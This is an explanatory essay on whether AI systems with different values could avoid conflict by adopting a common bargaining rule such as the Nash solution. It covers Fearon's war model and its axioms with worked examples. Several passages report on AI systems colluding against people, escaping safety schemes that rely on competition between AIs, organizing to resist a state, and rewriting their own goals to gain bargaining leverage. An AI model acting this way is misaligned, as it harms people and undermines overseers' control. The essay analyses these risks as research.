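# Shared bargaining solutions as a way to avoid conflict between AI systems with different values

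## What is being proposed, and what is a bargaining problem?

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal out of all the deals that two parties could make. Game theorists have studied such rules since at least 1950, mostly with people, firms and states in mind. Some researchers who worry about conflict between advanced AI systems now think these rules could help there too. If two systems with very different goals followed the same rule, they could settle a dispute without a fight, and neither would have to take on the other's goals. The obvious candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, devised by the mathematician John Nash. But several other reasonable rules pick different deals, so it matters a lot whether the systems end up with the same one.

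### A contested compute site

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same data center. Either could run it alone, or they could share it.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the site alone | 12 | 0 |
| B runs the site alone | 0 | 6 |
| They share it | 6 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are utilities, which represent how strongly each system prefers one outcome to another, including gambles. A's 6 for sharing is halfway between 0 and 12, so A is indifferent between sharing for certain and tossing a coin for sole use. B's 4 is two thirds of 6, so B would give up sharing only for a better than two-in-three chance of sole use. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by a hundred, or adding seven to each, would not change B's choices. Because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, we can't conclude from the table that A would benefit twice as much from the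 site as B would.

The two systems can also let chance decide. If they flip a fair coin between sole use by A and sole use by B, A gets 6 on average and B gets 3. A coin flip between sharing and sole use by A gives average payoffs of (9, 2), with A's payoff written first. On a graph of the payoffs, lotteries like these fill in all the space between the points from the table. The filled area is the *feasible set*, all the combinations of payoffs that the two systems could reach together. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no deal, here (0, 0).

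The classical problem consists of those two objects. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) treats bargaining as a two-person game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines the problem as a compact convex set of utility pairs and one point in it for the status quo. "Convex" means that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, which lotteries guarantee. "Compact" means that payoffs are bounded and the set includes its edge, so a rule that selects the best deal will have one to select. The description omits what A and B want the hardware for and who got there first, facts that matter only if they change the payoffs. This simplicity makes the theory attractive for parties whose values have little in common.

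Some feasible deals are wasteful. A coin toss for sole use gives A 6 and B 3, while sharing also gives A 6 but gives B 4, so neither has a reason to insist on the coin toss. The deals where one party can gain only if the other loses make up the *Pareto frontier*. In the example, it runs in a straight line from (0, 6) to (6, 4), where B gives up 1 for every 3 that A gains, and then in a steeper line from (6, 4) to (12, 0), where B gives up 2 for every 3. Every point on the frontier except its two ends is better for both systems than no deal. The systems agree that they should be somewhere on the frontier but disagree about where. They therefore face a *bargaining problem*, a situation where several deals are better for everyone than no deal but the parties rank those deals differently.

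Self-interest alone does not determine which deal the two systems will reach. Suppose each system names a deal, and the deal goes ahead only if both name the same one. If B names sharing, A gets 6 by naming it too and 0 by naming anything else. Likewise, if A names sharing, B gets 4 by naming it too and 0 otherwise. Both naming sharing is therefore a *Nash equilibrium* (a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution), meaning that neither system can do better by changing only its own choice. But every other deal on the frontier, including (9, 2) and (3, 5), is an equilibrium for the same reason. If A holds out for (9, 2) while B holds out for (3, 5), both get nothing.

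Real bargaining would be more complex than a naming game, but it can end the same way. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), two AI agents credibly report their demands to each other, along with what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, both fall back on their outside options. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might bargain over things such as the allocation of compute, legal settlements and the contents of the specification for a successor they train jointly. He does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, since each may have to commit while unsure what the other will do.

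People often get out of such situations by using a *focal point*, an option that the parties expect each other to choose because it stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that focal points matter especially in games with many possible equilibria, such as the contest over the site. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Sharing looks like a good candidate because it is the only outcome in the table in which both get something, but a system that habitually adds up payoffs might pick out sole use for A, which has the largest total.

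### Three kinds of game

Only some failures to cooperate are bargaining problems, and most of the well-known obstacles to cooperation in game theory have other remedies. Games with two options for each side illustrate the differences. In each table below, A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and A's payoff comes first.

The simplest case is *pure coordination*. Say that two systems have to exchange data and can use either of two formats.

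| | B: format 1 | B: format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: format 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: format 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

They can still fail to coordinate, for instance over a noisy channel. But any shared format suits them equally well, so one clear message or any convention solves the problem, and neither loses by giving way.

A *social dilemma* is harder. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs from Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

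| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each party has two motives to defect, which Baumann calls greed and fear. Greed is the extra 1 a party gets by exploiting a partner who cooperates (4 instead of 3), and fear is the 1 it keeps by not cooperating with a defector (1 instead of 0). Since defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, both defect and both end up with 1. Yet both know what cooperation would look like. Even taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2 each, so both would agree to (3, 3) if they could trust each other to keep the agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes remedies for this lack of trust. One party can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, or the two can play repeatedly, so that a party that defects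 now loses the other's cooperation later.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the bargaining problem with an asymmetric version of an old game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | B: Bach | B: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

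Neither player is tempted to cheat here. If A is going to hear Bach, B's best choice is also Bach, and neither gains from a mismatch. The remedies for the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore don't help, because even a perfectly enforceable contract is useless to parties who cannot agree on its terms. They need a rule that picks one of the good outcomes and that both will follow, even though one of them would have done better under a different rule.

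When the payoffs are symmetric, the parties may have an obvious way to agree. If the two concerts paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), they could toss a fair coin, which gives each party 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial *welfare function* selects the coin toss in that case. A welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes for the group, and it is impartial if swapping the parties' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Without symmetry, these functions can disagree. With the payoffs in the table, a rule that maximizes the total picks Bach, a rule that protects the worse-off party picks Stravinsky, and the Nash solution picks the coin toss. Each rule rests on a reasonable principle, and Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when the parties follow different principles of this kind.

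The compute site is also asymmetric, and changing the units cannot make it symmetric. Doubling B's payoffs makes sole use worth 12 to either system, but sharing then gives (6, 8), and no lottery gives the mirror image, (8, 6).

Impartiality can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two efficient equilibria, one with payoffs of (15, 10) to A and B and the other with payoffs of (1, 11). B prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function would choose it, because such a function must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both parties than (15, 10). This argument assumes that A's and B's units of utility are comparable, which utility theory alone does not establish. Where the parties accept a common scale, impartiality rules out outrageous demands but leaves the parties to settle which of the reasonable ones to accept.

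The categories can overlap. A contest over a compute site could easily involve both a dispute about how to divide it and a temptation to break the agreement afterwards, and solving one of these problems does not solve the other.

### A common rule in place of common values

The forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argues for working on conflict between AI systems rather than on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. It argues that alignment aims at "a tiny patch in value space", and that a system with any other values has reason to resist it. Such systems would voluntarily adopt a way of avoiding ruinous conflict, because it would serve their own purposes. The post suggests that people use their head start to add solutions to public training data, along with focal points on which later systems could coordinate. A shared bargaining solution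 is the natural thing to include, because it would give AI systems a common rule for dividing gains while letting their values differ.

A commenter on the post asks whether the hope is to find an argument for human values that any AI would accept. The reply is that the goal is only a value-neutral instrument, like escrow. An escrow agent holds what both sides have put in until each has delivered, so people who do not trust each other can still trade. The comparison illustrates neutrality well, because the agent does not have to care what the goods are for. But escrow addresses mistrust, which is the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It makes a trade safe once the parties have agreed on a price, but it does not determine the price. A bargaining solution has to settle the terms, and that is where the parties' interests conflict.

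### Cooperative AI

The research field closest to this proposal is *cooperative AI*. In its founding paper, Dafoe and colleagues define it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They group the skills involved into four categories: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. They also acknowledge that these skills can cause harm, since agents who cooperate well can exclude others, and the tools for making commitments are similar to those used for coercion.

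Part of the motivation was a complaint that AI research had focused too much on games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. AI's best-known successes in chess, go and two-player poker all came in such games. Dafoe and colleagues found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Yet such games are rare. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 with two players and two options each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The field therefore concentrates on *mixed-motive* settings, such as bargaining problems, in which interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

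Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a human who is in charge and a machine that should serve that human. Cooperative AI, their subject, is mainly about "horizontal" problems, between several parties whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. Solving the alignment problem does not solve the horizontal ones. If A serves one company faithfully and B serves another, they still compete for the compute site. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* draws the stronger conclusion that aligning AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them.

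Building every system to be generous would not be enough to avoid conflict, since two generous systems can still disagree about what a fair share is. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching curriculum, adds that developers have clear financial incentives to make agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit. Developers may also not coordinate with each other, as in the case Stastny and colleagues consider, where two companies each train a negotiating system independently and then deploy it. Each company may have chosen a defensible rule for its system, but the companies might not discover that the rules differ until the two systems meet.

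## Why would AI systems with different values prefer a deal to a fight?

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, written after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Dawn Drescher discusses *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. She thinks that averting them mostly means preventing AI systems from fighting each other. Her rough guess is that such a catastrophe has a 0.1% to 10% chance of happening by shortly after superintelligence arrives.

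She argues that avoiding conflict between AI systems is an easier problem than alignment, which most systems would have reason to resist. Drescher calls that resistance the *deployment problem*. A way to avoid conflict would not meet this resistance, because systems with almost any values lose gains from trade when they fight. She compares the two tasks to shooting at a range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the center of the target.

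The comparison makes the task look too easy, because a shooter can spare the bystanders without consulting anyone, while two bargainers have to agree on the same deal. Drescher herself has said that different methods of reaching agreement are incompatible. She also thinks that a single uncooperative system could ruin the peace even if it were only 1% as powerful as the others. If so, a method that appeals to most systems might not be enough. Still, considerable theory supports the central claim that almost everyone loses by fighting.

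### The range of deals that beat fighting

The theory comes from research on war. The political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could have agreed to the same outcome in advance and avoided the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models war as a costly lottery. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> for A and *c*<sub>B</sub> for B. On average, A gets *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>.

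Now suppose that they split the prize instead, with a share *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B, and that each values a share in proportion to its size. A prefers the split if *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which means *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. So both prefer any split between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the fight.

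If A has a 60% chance of winning and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. These add up to 0.8 because the fight would destroy the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In bargaining theory, (0.5, 0.3) is the disagreement point, and these splits lie on the Pareto frontier between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

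The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting does not depend on what either would do with the prize. If A wanted a data center to prove theorems and B wanted it to design drugs, the range would be the same as if both wanted it for the same purpose. The range does depend on how much each side values winning, because Fearon's costs are relative to the stakes. The more a party cares about winning, the smaller its *c*, so a party that cares enormously has a small *c* even if the fight would destroy most of what it owns.

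Fearon needs three further assumptions. There has to be a true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Neither party can be risk-seeking, so each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. The prize has to be divisible, so that some available split falls within the range. He considers none of these assumptions particularly strong for states.

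### Why wars happen anyway

A range of good deals is no use if the parties can't find one or can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon thinks essentially two things can stop rational states from settling: private information and an inability to commit. He considers a third, indivisible stakes, logically possible but less convincing.

Private information can prevent a deal by making both sides optimistic about winning. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 60%, but B, which has a secret weapon, puts A's chance at 30%. A still won't accept less than 0.5. B now expects 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and won't accept less than that, so the two demands add up to 1.1. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides once the gap between their estimates exceeds the total cost of the fight. B could tell A about the weapon to close the gap, but A has little reason to believe it, because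 B would gain by making the same claim even if it had no weapon. Demonstrating the weapon might show A how to defend itself. Fearon therefore blames the incentive to mislead, since the parties could fix ignorance alone by talking.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between AI systems and people. He expects this problem to be worse there than between states because AI capabilities are hard to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides may analyze the same information in very different ways.

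Commitment problems can cause a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% today, but B is growing quickly and A's chance will be 20% next year. A can get 0.5 by fighting now, but next year's bargaining range will run from only 0.1 to 0.3. To prevent an attack, B would have to promise A at least 0.5 permanently. But next year B will expect 0.7 from a fight and at most 0.5 from keeping its promise, so it will have a strong reason to reopen the deal. If B can't bind itself, A does better by attacking now. Fearon stresses that the growth in B's power does not cause the war by itself, because if B could make a binding promise, it could offer A a deal that A would accept instead of fighting. Goldstein thinks AI makes such shifts in power likely, since capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power.

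Some stakes seem impossible to divide, which would rule out a compromise. Fearon's example is the throne of Spain, which the rival candidates could hardly have shared. He doubts that such cases explain many wars, because parties can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

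Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains his reasoning with an imaginary war simulator that both sides trust. They run it once and give the winner the whole prize. With the numbers above, A's expected payoff is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for a real war, because the odds are the same but nothing gets destroyed. However, if B loses the simulated war, it gets nothing by handing over the prize and 0.3 by fighting a real war, so the scheme works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result.

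*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that predicting whether a dispute will end in war is almost as hard as predicting a coin toss.

### Which values break the argument?

The simulated war is also a good test of the claim that a deal beats fighting "whatever their values." It gives each party the same chances as a real war without the costs. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility will therefore prefer it, no matter what they want the prize for, as long as the costs of a real war are bad for them and everyone will honor the result. Some values violate the first condition, and others are a problem only when the second fails.

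The clearest exception is a pair of directly opposed goals. If A wants as many copies of some object as possible and B wants as few as possible, their conflict is *zero-sum* and they have nothing to bargain over. Drescher uses "zero-sum" more loosely, for fights in which both sides lose something, and her argument only works for those fights. Exact opposition is probably rare among systems whose goals were not formed in reaction to each other, since most pairs of goals conflict only over resources.

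*Spite* can create the same opposition between agents with ordinary goals. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Spite shrinks the bargaining range because the other side's losses from war offset the agent's own. In the earlier example, suppose B counts each unit that A gets as half a unit lost to itself. The most that B will concede then falls from 0.7 to about 0.63. If B counts each unit that A gets as a full unit lost, it will concede at most 0.6. If A also counts B's gains this way, the least that A will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and no deal is left that both prefer to war.

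That much spite on both sides would be extreme, but weaker forms may be easy to create by accident. Macé and colleagues note that if developers select whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent benefits as much from harming a rival as from improving its own performance. A system trained to imitate people could also pick up vengefulness, which is very common among humans, although a general wish to do others serious harm, whatever they have done, is rare. They suggest remedies such as selecting agents on absolute performance and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. They acknowledge that reducing spite has a drawback, which the example also illustrates. If B is known to be spiteful, it can hold out for a larger share, so an AI system that shares human values might get worse deals once it became less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small and think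 that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

A system with a taste for risk may reject every fixed split its opponent would accept, but the two can still reach a deal if lotteries are available and binding. Suppose that A's utility is the square of its share, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to A as the whole. Fighting is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match it, and B won't concede more than 0.7, so no fixed split is acceptable to both. A would still accept the simulated war, because it likes gambling and this gamble wastes less than a real war.

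An AI system that can restore itself from a backup may care little about losing hardware. If *c*<sub>A</sub> is zero, the range in the example shrinks to the splits between 0.6 and 0.7, but some room remains because B would still lose something by fighting. One side's indifference to losses therefore doesn't prevent a deal, and it even gets that side better terms.

Other systems might not want the resources. Researchers often assume that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire power and resources, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses of this claim establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. If he is right, it is less obvious that nearly every system would adopt a method for dividing resources. But Drescher's argument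 can still hold, since a system with no interest in the resources would have no reason to fight over them either.

The hardest case is a goal that forbids compromise. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describe an *unforgiving* agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) If two unforgiving agents prefer different settlements, they will fight. Clifton and colleagues consider the extreme forms of unforgivingness and spite unlikely, but treat them as the ends of a spectrum. Milder versions still narrow the range of acceptable deals, so a smaller misunderstanding can start a fight.

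Bargaining itself could make values that rule out compromise more common, even if few systems start with them. If B knows that A will fight rather than take less than 0.65, B does best to give A 0.65, because the remaining 0.35 is still more than the 0.3 that B expects from a fight. An uncompromising goal can therefore benefit the system that has it, as long as it doesn't demand more than the other side would concede. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its own utility function to bargain, make threats or resist blackmail more effectively. The argument requires that other agents can at least partly observe the change, since a secret change would not influence them. If two systems both toughened their goals in this way, they could eliminate every deal that both would originally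 have accepted.

### When highly capable systems would still fight

Clifton and colleagues ask whether very capable AI systems with ordinary values could still end up in a fight that leaves all of them worse off. They take two possible causes from Fearon, private information and commitment problems, and add a third, *miscoordination*, in which the parties could reach a peaceful outcome but choose incompatible actions.

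AI systems may have better remedies for the first two problems than states do. A could inspect a copy of B instead of taking B's word for its military strength. If B worried about revealing a weakness, copies of both systems could examine each other and report back only what was needed for a deal. The two could make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton and colleagues cite a result that an efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can disclose information and make commitments, each on condition that the other does its part.

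They see three reasons why these remedies might not arrive in time or work well enough. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can design trustworthy successors. Systems that could design such successors might delay doing so, because the work would take time and let a rival get ahead. And some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how hard they would fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them. Partial progress could make things worse, because an agent whose threats have become more credible may make more of them.

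Even if disclosure and commitment worked perfectly, the systems could still fail to coordinate. In the example, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.65 and B to accepting no less than 0.45, each expecting the other to give way. Both demands lie within the bargaining range, but they add up to 1.1. Each commitment could be a sensible gamble given what that system believed about the other. A shared bargaining solution is meant to prevent such clashes.

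Similar values do not guarantee a good outcome either. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide part of a service and choose a quality level for it from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent wants nearly what people want, since its payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if the two levels are equal.

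If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The other agent then does better by dropping to 5, and the same reasoning applies at every level. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and people get a worthless service. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that common learning algorithms would reach this equilibrium, and that with more quality levels, the agents' goals could be arbitrarily close to the human one without changing the result.

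This is a social dilemma, which a bargaining solution would not fix, but the example supports one part of Drescher's view. How well two systems get along depends heavily on their incentives, and making their values more similar may not change those incentives much. Conitzer and Oesterheld offer a second reading of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the groups' interests differ slightly.

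### Who benefits from the peace?

A deal between AI systems with different values may not benefit anyone else. In Fearon's model, A will never accept less than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, so B can get at most 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>, which is B's chance of winning plus the cost it can impose on A. In the running example, this maximum is 0.5. If B's chance of winning were 1% and it could impose a cost of only 0.01, B could get at most 2% of the prize. A party that can neither win nor do any damage gets nothing, and A has no reason to bargain with it.

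People could end up too weak to bargain with AI systems. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, because he thinks models of strategic conflict stop applying when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Animals already can't make demands, so their suffering affects a deal only if one of the bargainers cares about it. The same would be true of people who live next to a contested data center and need the water it uses.

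A powerless group can still benefit from a deal if one of the parties represents its interests. When one of the systems cares about human welfare, harm to people lowers that system's payoff, so any bargaining solution that uses its payoffs will take the harm into account. Macé and colleagues similarly argue that a war between AI systems can make the future much worse when at least one of them is sufficiently aligned, whereas systems that are all indifferent to people would ignore human preferences whether or not they fought. Alignment therefore matters more than Drescher's argument suggests. The systems don't all have to share human values, but people have much less to gain from peace if none of them do.

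Another option is to give weaker parties some power before the bargaining starts. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would help people keep their bargaining position, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, so that neither side has to rely on force. However, those who already have power must agree to share it. They can't be sure that the systems they build will stay loyal, and they may one day need the same protection, so they have some selfish reason to agree. But that reason won't persuade anyone who is confident of locking in their own values.

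AI systems could also cooperate against people. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that cooperation between AI systems is sometimes unwelcome. Pricing algorithms that learn to collude, for example, would deprive customers of the benefits of price competition. Some AI safety proposals also rely on competition between AI systems, and would fail if the systems cooperated. Goldstein describes how AI systems might go from organizing strikes to pooling money and defending each other, until they could resist a small state. A shared rule for dividing the gains would make such an alliance easier to hold together, because its members would have less to disagree about.

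Making AI systems bad at cooperating in order to prevent collusion would also hamper the aligned ones. Macé and colleagues warn that spite could stop aligned systems from forming alliances that deter misaligned ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest a more selective approach, since many of the research questions about how to produce cooperation also apply to how to prevent it. Developers could try to block collusion in markets and in safety tests while still helping systems settle disputes that would otherwise turn destructive. It is uncertain whether they can do both, because a system that has learned to divide gains with a rival could use the same skill to collude.

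## Which deal does the Nash solution pick, and what do its rivals pick?

The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If *x* is a deal and *d* is the disagreement point, it maximizes

(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*x*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

over all deals that are at least as good for both parties as no deal. In the contest over the compute site, no deal pays (0, 0), so the product is just A's payoff times B's. Sharing scores 6 × 4 = 24. A coin toss between sharing and sole use by A, worth (9, 2), scores 18, and (3, 5) scores 15. Nothing else in the feasible set reaches 24, so under the Nash solution the two systems share the site.

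It isn't obvious why a bargaining rule should maximize the product of the parties' gains. Nash derived this rule by listing conditions, called *axioms*, that a reasonable rule should satisfy and proving that only this one satisfies them all. Those who proposed rival rules mostly used the same method with different axioms, so much of the dispute is about which axioms to keep.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two ways to interpret a bargaining rule. Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers will agree on, while others treat a rule as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's. A proposal that AI systems adopt a rule in advance is closer to a recommendation. Some axioms are easier to defend under one interpretation than under the other.

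### Nash's four axioms

Let *S* be the feasible set and *F*(*S*, *d*) the deal that a rule picks, with payoffs *F*<sub>A</sub> and *F*<sub>B</sub>.

*Pareto optimality* requires the chosen deal to be on the Pareto frontier. If *F*(*S*, *d*) = *x*, then *S* contains no *y* that is at least as good as *x* for both parties and better for one. Nash used a slightly weaker version, which rules out a deal only if another is better for both parties.

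*Symmetry* requires that parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. If *S* contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*), and *d*<sub>A</sub> = *d*<sub>B</sub>, then *F*<sub>A</sub> = *F*<sub>B</sub>. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill. Without it, a rule could always pick A's favorite deal and still satisfy the other three axioms.

*Invariance to rescaling* means that changing the units or zero point of a utility scale must not change which deal is picked. Suppose *λ* replaces every payoff pair (*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>) with (*m*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>A</sub>, *m*<sub>B</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>), where *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are positive. Then *F*(*λ*(*S*), *λ*(*d*)) = *λ*(*F*(*S*, *d*)). Nash did not list this among his conditions, because it follows from his account of utility, in which the rescaled numbers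 represent the same preferences.

Under *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, parties who lose some options but not the deal they would have picked should still pick that deal. In symbols, if *T* is a subset of *S* that contains *F*(*S*, *d*), then *F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*S*, *d*). Nash reasoned that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other deals, and that such a promise shrinks the set of options without giving them a reason to change their minds.

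People have argued about this last axiom ever since. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence", which doesn't assume that the lost options were irrelevant. He notes that Nash had misgivings by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that if the lost options mostly favored one party, the deal should perhaps shift too. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, considers the axiom especially appropriate for an arbitrator, who chooses among deals much as an individual chooses among goods. In live negotiations, an option that nobody takes can still matter strategically.

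### Why only one rule satisfies them

Suppose a rule *F* satisfies all four axioms. We can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash deal is (1, 1). At the compute site, we divide A's payoffs by 6 and B's by 4, so sole use by A becomes (2, 0), sharing becomes (1, 1) and sole use by B becomes (0, 1.5). Invariance means that *F* must pick the same arrangement as it did in the original units.

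In these units, no feasible deal has payoffs that add up to more than 2. To see why, imagine that one did, and write it as (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* greater than 0. The feasible set is convex, so it also includes a lottery that gives this deal with a small probability *t* and the Nash deal otherwise. The product of the payoffs from that lottery is

(1 + *ta*)(1 + *tb*) = 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*.

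When *t* is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But the Nash deal has the largest possible product, 1, so no such deal can exist. At the compute site, the totals are 2 for sole use by A, 2 for sharing and 1.5 for sole use by B.

The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set, bounded by the line where the payoffs add up to 2. (Nash used a square with one side on that line.) For the larger set, *F* would pick (1, 1), because symmetry requires equal payoffs and Pareto optimality requires a deal on the line. That deal is also in the feasible set, so by independence *F* picks it there too. Converting back to the original units gives the Nash deal, which at the compute site is (6, 4).

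Dropping symmetry gives a family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximize A's gain to the power *p* times B's gain to the power 1 − *p*, where *p* represents A's bargaining power. At the compute site, sharing remains the solution for any *p* between 1/3 and 1/2. But if *p* is 2/3, the deal moves to (8, 2.67), with a one-in-three chance that A gets sole use. Two systems that both use "the Nash solution" can therefore disagree if one thinks it deserves more weight.

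### When an improvement makes a party worse off

Suppose engineers find a better schedule for the site, worth 9 to A and 3 to B. Previously B could get at most 2 when A got 9. Every old deal is still available, but the product of the new schedule's payoffs is 27, so the Nash solution switches to it and B's payoff falls from 4 to 3. B would therefore have had a reason to hide the schedule if it had found it first.

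Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from four axioms, with *individual monotonicity* in place of independence. Let *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> be the most that each party could get from any deal that the other likes at least as much as no deal. If the feasible set grows but *a*<sub>B</sub> stays the same, A's payoff must not fall, and the same holds with the parties reversed. The new schedule leaves the maximums at 12 and 6, so under this axiom neither system's payoff may fall.

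The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain:

(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) / (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) = (*x*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / (*a*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

At the original site, each system gets 4/7 of its maximum, or about (6.86, 3.43). A and B can implement this with a random draw, with a 6/7 chance that they share and a 1/7 chance that A gets sole use. With the better schedule, each gets 3/5 of its maximum, or (7.2, 3.6), so both benefit from the discovery.

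The uniqueness proof uses a symmetric set smaller than the feasible set, whereas Nash's uses a larger one. If we choose units so that each party's maximum is 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal has equal payoffs (*z*, *z*), with *z* = 4/7 at the compute site. The set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*z*, *z*) is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (*z*, *z*) from it. The real feasible set contains this smaller set and has the same maximums, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than *z*. Since (*z*, *z*) is on the frontier, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so both get exactly *z*.

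Without independence, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when a deal it didn't pick is ruled out. Suppose a regulation limits A's chance of sole use to one in three. The original Kalai-Smorodinsky deal needs a chance of only one in seven, so it remains legal. But the most A can get is now 8 instead of 12, so the solution shifts to about (5.54, 4.15). The Nash solution stays at (6, 4). Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution accept this shift because they think a party that gives up a better prospect has a stronger claim. The *Bargaining Solutions* (2011) blog post quotes Thomson's view that ordinary people readily understand and endorse monotonicity. However, a party gains from having a very good best case, even one that nobody expects to happen, and the two systems might well disagree about how good it would be.

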